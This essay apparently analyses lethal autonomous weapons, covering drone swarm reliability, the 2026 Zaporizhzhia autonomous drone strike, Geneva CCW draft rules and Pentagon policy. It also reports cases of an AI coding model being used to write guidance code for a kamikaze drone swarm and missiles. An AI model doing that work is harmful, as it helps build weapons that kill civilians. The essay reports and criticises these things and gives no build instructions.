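The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another instead of each having its own pilot. Armies are already trying out coordinated attacks. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports on a live-fire demonstration that included such attacks.

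Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, made a military case for drone swarms in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* in 2022. He argued that emergent behaviour may make each drone less predictable but the swarm more reliable. If one drone fails or takes an odd route, others can still complete the mission, and the swarm is harder for an enemy to stop. He concluded that whether a swarm is predictable enough depends on whether one judges the single drone or the group.

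A calculation with invented figures shows where this argument works. Twenty drones fly over an area that contains one enemy vehicle and one civilian vehicle. Each drone has a 30 percent chance of recognising the enemy vehicle and a 1 percent chance of mistaking the civilian one for a target. A drone attacks anything it identifies as a target, and the drones' errors are independent.

The mission fails only if all twenty drones miss the enemy vehicle. The chance of that is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand, so the mission is almost certain to succeed. But the civilians are endangered if even one drone attacks their vehicle, and the chance that none does is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. The swarm therefore endangers the civilians about 18 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a single drone.

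The swarm can also protect bystanders if its drones have to agree before attacking. If three drones must identify the same target, the swarm attacks the enemy vehicle 96 percent of the time and the civilian one only about 0.1 percent of the time. These figures depend heavily on the drones' errors being independent. If all the drones run the same network and receive nearly the same image, they will tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, voting provides no benefit, and the mission's chance of success falls back to 30 percent.

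Limits on where each drone may fly or fire can also help, because a swarm that stays inside an area with no civilians puts few bystanders at risk, even if its drones take odd routes. A swarm can confuse an enemy and still be predictable to its own side. Its program can choose routes with a formula and a secret starting number, and anyone who has both can work out the routes in advance.

An experiment with language models supports part of Trusilo's argument. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and a choice of two servers. One server could complete six jobs and the other two. When all the agents had the same information, those running GPT-6.1 Sol all chose the larger server, so they completed six of a possible eight jobs. Giving each agent a different random number, with no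 instructions about its use, raised the average to 7.25 completed jobs. Giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12.

The agents chose the larger server about equally often whether their numbers were the same or different. The improvement came from differences within each group, which spread the agents across the servers. Drones searching a wide area might benefit in the same way. But the numbers had no effect on agents running Claude Haiku 5.5. The experiment also measured only completed jobs, which correspond to the success of a mission, not the safety of people nearby.

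A larger swarm is not always more likely to complete its mission. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, deliberately caused failures in a robot swarm and found that, in the worst case, reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew. Partial failures did the damage, because a robot that loses its motors but keeps transmitting can hold the others back, while one that shuts down completely drops out of the group. In the simulations in *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), swarms coped well with individual failures unless too few working robots remained or some robots depended on a failed one.

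*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) points out that testing swarms is difficult because each test covers only one instance of their behaviour. Even a mathematical proof about a swarm of a given size may not hold if the swarm gains or loses one robot. This is a serious limitation for an armed swarm, which is likely to lose robots under fire.

Simulations let researchers test many drone losses cheaply. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026) removed between 10 and 75 percent of a simulated swarm at random. Its simulator was deterministic, and repeating 1,920 earlier runs gave exactly the same results. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) used a program to search for ways to make simulated drones crash by feeding them false positions. The program found more weak points in larger swarms, which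 is unsurprising because 15 drones form 105 pairs that might collide, while five form only ten.

Wind and radio interference make it impossible to repeat an outdoor experiment exactly, and few researchers test outdoors. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 recent papers that proposed new methods for swarms. Only 8 percent included any outdoor experiment, and only 1 percent flew more than three drones.

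Their own tests included six flights with eight drones. Each drone repeatedly calculated every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast the result. If its set overlapped with another drone's, it took avoiding action. The drones avoided all collisions. Each check took about half a second, mostly because the radio link was slow. The method works because every drone in the swarm broadcasts where it might go. Pedestrians and civilian cars don't, so protecting them would depend on the drones' sensors and classifiers.

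## Zaporizhzhia, 2026: an autonomous drone with readable code and no clear culprit

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that the drone had flown without a pilot. In the newspaper's reconstruction (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*), people sent the drone to that gas station, and an AI system on board then chose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks.

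Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Almost everything known about it therefore comes from Ukrainian officers, officials and drone experts.

The drone was a Molniya, a plywood aircraft with a range of up to 40 kilometres and one of Russia's cheapest weapons. A pilot normally steers it by radio, which gives Ukraine a signal to detect and jam. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a newer version that has no control antenna and carries only a camera and a computer. Both armies already used AI to steer drones over the last stretch of an attack, after a pilot had picked the target. The newer Molniya needs no pilot to pick the target.

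Ukrainian officials say Russia first tested these drones in Zaporizhzhia in May. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using them there in large numbers. He wrote in a post that a drone detector "no longer saves you" (quoted in Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*).

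### What investigators found and what they inferred

| Found | Inferred | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering | A drone that flies to programmed coordinates needs no radio link either |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run neural networks | The computer chose the target | The same parts could serve for navigation alone |
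| Stored images of the terrain | The drone followed landmarks | None that seems likely |
| Code listing kinds of object, such as propane tanks | Developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack them | The software may have included functions that this flight did not use |

The drone's code is better evidence than its Nvidia computer, because the code bears directly on whether the machine picked the target. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that the computer was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But anyone can buy that computer, a Jetson Orin, for a few hundred dollars, and its presence shows only what the drone could have computed. Outsiders have checked the code less than any other evidence. Ukrainian officials told Kramer what it contained, while Nvidia confirmed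 only the make of the computers, from photographs.

Those photographs were of other drones. Officials showed reporters two that had failed to explode, and the Russian news outlet Meduza (2026) points out that the Times article shows no wreckage from the fatal drone. Kramer writes that the forensic team examined debris from the fatal strike, and that the computer "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was unencrypted, which let investigators read its images and code. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* also reports readable computers from both this attack and intact test drones. However, about six drones flew in the group, so a computer from the attack did not necessarily come from the one that hit the wall. This makes little difference if they all ran the same software, but that is not certain in a series of experimental weapons.

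Ukrainian officials are not neutral witnesses, because their country is at war with Russia and would benefit from tighter controls on the chips that reach it. But their account fits an earlier report. Before the strike, Beskrestnov had reported that a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no control antenna attacked a Ukrainian facility. He also noted that one drone Ukraine had shot down carried a circuit meant to blow it up if someone opened the cover. The makers had left the drone's computer unencrypted, and the circuit was evidently meant to stop anyone from reading it.

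### From the launch to the wall

The software described by Ukrainian officials has layers, like the invented air-defence weapon in the first section.

1. Operators chose the area by programming the drone to fly to one gas station.
2. On the way, the computer compared the camera's view with its stored images of the ground and corrected the course.
3. Near the station, a recognition program searched the picture for objects on its list.
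4. Once it found one, the drone was to steer towards it until impact.

Accounts differ on how the drone failed to avoid a building. Tom's Hardware reports that it failed to clear an apartment block, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a building. The first version suggests that the drone was too low, and the second that it was too far to one side. Investigators do not appear to have published a flight path that would show which is correct.

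The navigation layer could have caused the crash. If the stored images were ordinary overhead photographs, they would have shown where a building stood but not how tall it was. Unlike the lidar on Uber's car, a single camera does not measure distance directly. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second, so if its software recognised a wall only from 50 metres away, it would have less than two seconds to turn.

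The crash could also have happened during the final approach. Even if the camera had a clear view of the tanks, the drone may not have had a clear path to them, because its wings need room and it swings wide when it turns. A gust of wind, a jammed control surface or damage from gunfire may instead have caused the crash.

If the drone was still navigating when it crashed, it had not yet selected a target, and the target-selection software that made the strike news played no part in the collision. Kramer's sources could say only that propane tanks were the most likely target.

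### A target list that investigators could read

Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Kramer writes that an AI system derives its own rules from data, so no one can fully predict what it might do. Both descriptions can be correct, because they apply to different parts of the software. Somebody chose which kinds of object to put on the list, and a reader can check that choice. But the program that recognises those objects uses learned rules, and nobody can tell from the list whether it would mistake a water tank or a boiler for a propane tank. If Kushnikov is right about the training, the developers also had to hope that real tanks would look enough like simulated ones.

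If investigators recovered the trained network along with the list, they could test this by running the network on photographs of the gas station, taken from different heights and distances, and checking what it labelled. They could not replay the crash without the camera's footage, and nobody has reported finding any. Uber's car, by contrast, had stored every label and predicted path.

However well the recognition program worked, the target list alone was not enough to predict the deaths. Someone who knew only that the drone attacked propane tanks would have predicted a fire at a gas station. To predict that the drone would explode against a wall with people sheltering beneath it, they would also have needed to know its route, the height of the building, how well the drone could avoid obstacles, and where people would run when they heard or saw the drone coming.

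Officials have described what the drone would attack, but nobody has described a rule that would make it turn away from people. Some experts Kramer cites argue that armies should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons, because a weapon that can see what it is about to hit is safer than a shell or an unguided bomb. That argument works only if developers train the weapon to recognise people, not just targets such as propane tanks, and give it a rule for calling off the attack.

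### Malfunction or foreseeable harm

If a control surface jammed, the crash was what Seixas-Nunes calls a malfunction, meaning a technical failure. If the developers gave the drone no reliable way to avoid buildings, the crash was closer to what he calls an accident, which results from human fault. The crash would count as emergent behaviour if each layer met its specification but the combination caused the crash. For example, the navigation layer might have kept the drone at a height that was safe for straight flight, and the drone might then have had to turn past a taller building to reach a tank that the recognition layer had correctly identified. There is no public evidence that this happened.

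All these explanations concern why the drone hit the wall, not the decision to send explosives to a gas station in a city. If every layer had worked, the drone would have struck propane tanks where people fill their cars. The crash probably changed who died, and perhaps how many, but the attack would have endangered civilians either way. This kind of harm was therefore foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted this particular crash.

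Operators could also have foreseen roughly how often such crashes would occur. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launches up to ten Molniyas of all kinds a day towards Zaporizhzhia. To use invented figures, if two of those ten are autonomous and one autonomous drone in twenty hits something on the way, operators should expect a crash about every ten days. A military that had been testing the drones since May would have had some basis for estimating the real rate, at least from flights whose results it could observe.

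Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had repeatedly aimed autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, and at military recruitment centres. In May, Russian forces used a different AI-guided drone, the V2U, against gas stations in Kharkiv, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). Nobody outside Russia seems to know why it chose these targets. Propane tanks are large and look much alike, which would make them convenient for testing a recognition program, but that is a guess.

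A pilot might have avoided the wall or turned away on seeing people. But having a person choose the target did not guarantee restraint, since Russian airstrikes have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, nearly all of them before these drones existed. The stronger objection to removing the pilot is that it took away the last chance for anyone to change their mind.

### The people and companies behind the flight

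| Who | Part in the strike | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Programmed the destination and launched the drone | Ukraine's preliminary assessment names the 50th Varyag Brigade as the main user of the autonomous Molniya, alongside a unit called Rubicon |
| Commanders | Approved the tests and the kinds of target, or allowed them | No names |
| Software developers | Wrote the target list and trained the recognition program | No names |
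| Drone builders | Built the aircraft | Workshops near the front build Molniyas, and the state arms group Rostec offered the model for export in June |
| Nvidia | Designed and sold the computer | Confirmed the model from photographs |
| Resellers | Got the computer to Russia | No names |

The drone used a mass-market computer, so the only participant that has answered questions is the computer's manufacturer, Nvidia. The company told the Times that the Jetson Orin is a consumer-grade product for "students, developers and startups", and that it does not sell the computer in Russia, although resellers offer it widely. It told Gizmodo that it cannot track products after selling them but would act if it found a customer violating US export controls.

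This answer is reasonable for a single computer, since nobody at Nvidia could have known where this one would end up, but it is less satisfactory for the trade as a whole. The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found the same model in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The computer's markings showed that it was made in March 2025, after Western governments had restricted such exports to Russia. US officials have identified China and Hong Kong as major transit points for restricted technology. Nvidia must know by now that its computers regularly reach Russian weapons, even if it cannot tell which buyer will pass one on.

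The operators and commanders were much closer to the deaths. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that when software selects the target, it becomes less clear whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state should answer for the result. It adds that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video for investigators. The wreckage at Zaporizhzhia revealed an unusual amount about the program but did not identify anyone. People chose the gas station, loaded the images of the route and launched the drone, and the Russian armed forces presumably know who they were. Their anonymity is due more to Russia's silence than to the complexity of the software. Whether a court could convict them depends on legal tests of intent and command.

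### Attack software written with a language model

Drone software can also be developed with the help of an AI model, as the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and for the first time includes conventional weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports six weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Russian cases included freelancers developing a swarm of autonomous kamikaze drones.

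No published source appears to connect these freelancers with the Zaporizhzhia drone. The dates overlap, since Russia was testing the autonomous Molniya from May. The drones that attacked the gas station also flew in a group, but nobody has reported that the drones coordinated as a swarm, and many people in Russia write drone software.

The Yemen case shows more clearly what a language model can change. A group there used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of software engineers to write guidance and control code for missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. In an interview carried by Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software a year earlier. In a companion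 article, Anthropic notes that such work has typically required highly trained engineers.

Code from a language model is ordinary text, so an investigator could read it as easily as code written by a person, but the origin of its rules is harder to establish. If a freelancer asked a model for a working program and installed the result, they may never have noticed a particular threshold in it, and no engineer will remember choosing it. The freelancer still decided to put the program in a weapon without checking it.

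### The test near Bakhmut

About two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike, Ukraine reportedly tried a much cruder rule. According to Small Wars Journal, in about mid-2024 ten drones flew towards the front near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, cut their communications and searched for targets with onboard AI. An earlier article in the same journal (2026) describes them as quadcopters instructed to destroy everything they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) puts the toll at two or more.

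The story became public only in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company made the drones, told it to New Scientist. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed and has drones to sell, so he has reasons to advertise what his products can do. The evidence is weaker than for Zaporizhzhia, where there are at least bodies, wreckage and a date.

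Small Wars Journal writes that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. Bondar made a narrower claim about Zaporizhzhia, calling it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) broadened this to the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, which would be much harder to establish. These claims depend on what counts as autonomous. The Patriot battery that killed Lieutenant White in 2003 was in automatic mode and fired without a further decision by its crew, although its software had no trained network.

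AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy's prediction of what his drones would do: "Everything it sees will be killed." He could predict this confidently because the rule made almost no distinctions, so the drones would have attacked a medic or a soldier trying to surrender like any other target. The people who launched them believed that only enemy soldiers were in the area, in which case the drones did not need to tell soldiers from civilians. If that belief was wrong, the drones could not correct the mistake, and nobody could call them back because there was no video link.

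The rule in the Zaporizhzhia drone was far more selective, covering only certain kinds of object. Yet that drone killed three civilians, while the ten near Bakhmut reportedly killed only soldiers. The main reason is where people sent them. That choice determined who was in danger, and people made it before the software had anything to recognise.

Both incidents fit poorly with León Castellanos-Jankiewicz's claim that machines are now producing "violence exceeding human intent". Castellanos-Jankiewicz, of the Asser Institute, cites them in arguing for new treaty rules, and writes that the law relies too heavily on the idea of a soldier making a deliberate choice. The people who launched the drones near Bakhmut intended the deaths there. At Zaporizhzhia, the wall was presumably not an intended target, but the gas station was. His concern about weapons that operate unobserved is better founded,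 because without wreckage or a witness there may be no evidence of what anyone intended.

Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the test. He is now building a battery of 64 autonomous drones to intercept other aircraft. A person will have to act only at the last step.

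## Geneva, 2026: draft rules on predictability and human control

On 4 September 2026, two months after the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, government experts in Geneva agreed on draft rules for autonomous weapons. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

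The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted the rules. Its report covers three years of sessions, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The group's task was to write the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be a treaty. In March, Reuters reporter Le Poidevin (2026) described the aim as a non-binding text that all 128 states could accept.

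The group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025. Delegates changed much of its wording and some of its substance before they adopted the report, so it is a guide to the final rules but not to their exact wording. The chair explained many of the changes at meetings transcribed in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) and other records. Speech-recognition software produced these transcripts, so they may misquote speakers.

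### Which weapons the rules cover

The December draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still meets this definition if a person has set the target's parameters.

On the last day of the talks the chair put two interpretations on record, according to the United Nations transcript. The first was that the definition applies according to what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. The second was that a weapon is not excluded from the definition merely because people specified a category of targets, if the software then decides which objects in that category to attack. The second interpretation does not cover cases where the people planning an attack have themselves selected a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation.

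On this reading, a Patriot battery is an autonomous weapon because it can start engagements itself, and it apparently still counts as one when its crew decides to fire. The definition used for the earlier cases is narrower and would exclude the battery that shot down the Tornado.

### Predicting effects

The December draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as required in the circumstances by international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. It also asks states to ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control those effects.

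Neither provision requires anyone to predict the weapon's behaviour in detail. A commander need not know which route each drone in a swarm will take if she can say what the swarm will and will not destroy. The draft would therefore allow software that is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, as long as the possible outcomes stay within known bounds. But the people who use the weapon must be able to make this prediction themselves. It would not be enough for an engineer thousands of miles away to know about a fault, as one did with the Patriot's drifting range gate in 1991.

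The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants more than this and has called for states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons outright, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) notes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Three days before the final session, ICRC (2026) published a working paper on the elements it considers critical for a binding treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the session that control is layered, and that states should first rule out the systems that make control and judgement hardest and then restrict the rest.

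The draft bans certain uses of a weapon, whereas the ICRC's proposal would ban the weapon itself. Under the draft, the same drone could be lawful over empty sea and unlawful over a city, and a commander would have to judge each use. The ICRC's ban would rule out the worst cases at the design stage, so nobody would have to judge them in a hurry.

During a debate about keeping the word "anticipated" in the text, Singapore's delegate made the point that best answers the ICRC. The delegate said that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction, and that the ICRC's own commentaries accept that lawyers assess a weapon by its normal or expected use. No weapon is perfectly predictable, so a ban on unpredictable ones needs some threshold. In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,500 coalition flights. People would disagree about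 whether that counts as predictable, and the December draft sets no figure that would settle the question. A ban would be easiest to apply to a weapon that nobody had tested properly or one that kept learning in the field. For most other weapons, each state would probably use its own threshold.

A late change weakened a related provision. The December draft required states to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. On 3 September the chair said that such understanding is difficult to ensure, and that the new wording required only that these "can be understood". A weapon could meet this requirement even if its crews did not know its limitations. For example, Army tests before 2003 had revealed that the Patriot's software could misclassify what it tracked, so crews could have understood the weakness, but nobody had taught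 them about it.

### Control and human judgement

In December the central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the last week it had become "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgement. On 1 September, the Human Rights Watch delegate strongly recommended applying "human" to both control and judgement (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

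Israel welcomed the new word order because some readers took the old phrase to mean that a person must go on controlling the weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom argued that human control is only one of several kinds a weapon may need. This is technically true, since a timer that shuts a drone down after ten minutes controls it without anyone watching. Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the rest of the paragraph made clear that people exercise the control.

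The ICRC is closer to these governments than its call for a ban might suggest. Its delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon itself.

Delegates disagreed more sharply about timing. Under one proposal, people should remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had a minute at most. Singapore's objection is sound, but if nobody can usefully intervene once the weapon is on, people have to exercise their judgement beforehand, through testing and the limits they set.

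### Limits on targets, time and area

The December draft lists several such limits:

- Those responsible restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out on its own.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning while in use.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
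- It operates only inside a defined perimeter and against military objects.

These are the most useful provisions in the draft, because they reduce the harm a weapon can do even when nobody can predict its behaviour. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and a software fault could send it in any direction. With half an hour of flying time, it could reach anywhere within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. If a timer brings it down after three minutes, that area shrinks to about 79 square kilometres. Cutting the time to a tenth cuts the area to a hundredth, whatever the software does, provided that the timer works separately from it.

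However, the draft contains no numbers. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that it sets no maximum area or duration, and argued that treating the measures as optional would therefore make them meaningless. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" might have that effect. Canada argued instead that measures should depend on the context and were not cumulative obligations.

The ICRC also asked the group to restore an earlier restriction limiting targets to objects that are military "by nature". A tank is always a military object, but a warehouse becomes one only through its location, its intended purpose or its use by an army. A recognition program can learn what warehouses look like, but a picture seldom shows who is using one. The restriction would suit the abilities of such software better than a general instruction to attack military objects.

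Türkiye put on record its understanding that the rule on mission parameters still allows a weapon to navigate and protect itself autonomously within limits that a person has approved. That seems necessary, since a drone that cannot correct its own course is of little use. But if the aircraft is carrying explosives, its navigation software can also kill people.

### Testing and accountability

Before deployment and throughout a weapon's life, the December draft asks states to carry out legal reviews, test the weapon with realistic simulations, train its operators, and reduce both bias in the data and automation bias. States should also review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Most of these provisions use "should". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, argued in *Box IV*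 (2026) that states should negotiate the text into a binding instrument.

The rule on modifications would be hard to apply to a case like the wartime change to the Patriot's clock conversion, which would have looked to a reviewer like a small improvement in arithmetic. If a change needs review only when it has a significant impact, somebody has to recognise that impact beforehand, and often the review is needed to find it.

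On accountability, the draft begins from the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed this principle. States, parties to a conflict and individuals stay responsible for their decisions throughout the weapon's life. States must ensure individual accountability through a chain of human command, and have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. They should also provide interfaces that operators can understand, written guidance and training. On 3 September the chair said he had cut one of the last paragraphs, apparently the one on investigations, to its essence to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters".

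The December draft does not require a weapon to record what its software does, which is a serious omission. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash from the car's stored data, but they had no recording from Dhahran. According to Human Rights Watch, the September draft had provisions to make weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and traceability might include keeping records. But the chair said that some delegations objected to terms in one paragraph because they had no agreed meaning in the law of war, and these were probably the terms they objected to.

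### The Pentagon's own rules

The United States already has more specific rules. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The latest published revision appears to be from January 2023. Since late 2023, Congress has required the department to report any change to the directive within 30 days.

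| Question | Geneva draft of December 2025 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| How should the military test the weapon? | With realistic simulations of its use | In realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts |
| What if it cannot keep to its limits? | People can deactivate it, or it disables itself | It ends the engagement or asks an operator |
| What follows a change to the software? | A legal review, if the impact is significant | New testing if the way the system operates has changed, for instance through learning |
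| Who approves it? | Each state conducts its own legal review | Senior officials, before development and again before use |

Each senior review involves three top officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, do not need the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but the law now requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver.

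The directive is stricter than the Geneva draft about re-testing, and the Patriot failure at Dhahran shows why that matters. But a short test would have missed the clock error behind that failure, so testing also has to resemble actual use, including how long crews leave the weapon running.

Neither the draft rules nor the Pentagon directive bans fully autonomous weapons, and the directive's "appropriate" is as open to interpretation as the draft's "context-appropriate". The directive does specify which officials must sign off, but it is only department policy, and the department can rewrite it.

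### Whether existing law is enough

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions. The delegate also said that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians, and that human control was important but each state should decide what form it takes. Türkiye joined the September consensus but insisted that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. It said that "must" in the text referred only to obligations each state already had.

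This position has considerable merit. The law of war applies to all weapons, whatever their technology, as the draft states. An army that fires on civilians is already breaking the law, and one that ignores the existing rules may well ignore new ones. Detailed rules about software can also go out of date quickly.

Austria answered that without common rules there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The American directive supports Austria's argument, although the United States opposed a treaty mandate. The general duty to anticipate a weapon's effects does not specify how much testing is enough or when to repeat it, and the Pentagon found it necessary to set this out in the directive. Other armed forces need the same guidance. If each state decides for itself what control means, a state that launches a weapon also decides whether it tested the weapon enough. This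 seems a stronger reason for new rules than the hope that they would restrain a government determined to attack civilians.

### A drone out of contact, and the companies that build it

Castellanos-Jankiewicz accepts that the September report is a good start but thinks it leaves two gaps. Its language covers human control before and during deployment. Once jamming cuts a drone off from its operators, only what people did before the launch can count as human control, and they never saw the particular object that the drone attacked. There may also be no way to check afterwards what the drone detected. He also objects that the text gives no responsibility to the technology companies that build these systems.

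The limits described above partly answer the first objection. A timer, a boundary and a short list of targets all work without a radio link, and it is easier to judge a commander by the limits she set than by what a machine detected. If she gave a drone two hours of flying time over a town, investigators can criticise that decision without its camera footage. But they need to know what limits she set, and if the drone explodes behind enemy lines, its settings are lost. This part of his objection therefore still holds unless there is a duty to keep a copy of the settings at the launch site.

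His account of the technology is less convincing. He writes that machine-learning systems adapt in real time and can find opportunities their designers did not foresee, and he links this to OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. The agents in that experiment developed their surprising strategies during training, but a drone with a frozen network does not learn in flight. It can still encounter scenes unlike any in its training, which is reason enough to worry about how it will behave.

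Weapons treaties normally bind states, which can regulate manufacturers through their own laws and contracts. The December draft would require states to prevent and suppress violations by persons under their jurisdiction, which could include a company's staff. Under the draft, states were also to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing on 3 September because some delegations would not accept the treaty-like "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. Türkiye said that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data, the material an investigator would most want from a company.

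### A supplier that refused

Companies can also set limits. In early 2026 Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon after refusing to license its AI models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI. Anthropic tied the limit on weapons to what its models could reliably do and did not present it as permanent.

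Anthropic did not refuse all military work. CIGI, citing press reports, writes that American forces used Anthropic's Claude models in operations in Iran to assess intelligence, plan strikes and work through possible battlefield situations. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. In these uses, a person could still reject the model's proposals.

A supplier has a clear advantage in such a dispute because it has usually seen its model fail in more ways than the customer has. A language model is also a doubtful component for a weapon. Experiments by Thinking Machines showed that the same question can get a different answer depending on how busy the server is.

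The argument against Anthropic is that voters can remove a government, so decisions about national defence belong to it, and a private company should not overrule them through a licence. The Pentagon also has its own procedure, in Directive 3000.09, for checking whether a weapon is reliable. But that procedure does not oblige any company to sell the Pentagon components, and an engineer who thinks a product is unfit for a purpose is normally expected to say so. A supplier's limit is weak mainly because it binds only that supplier. A competitor can take the contract, and the supplier can change its own terms at any time.

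### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The experts had recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November, endorse their rules and decide what the group should do next. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the adopted report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and said that another round of discussion without a clear aim would solve nothing.

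Many states supported going further. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft in 2027. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

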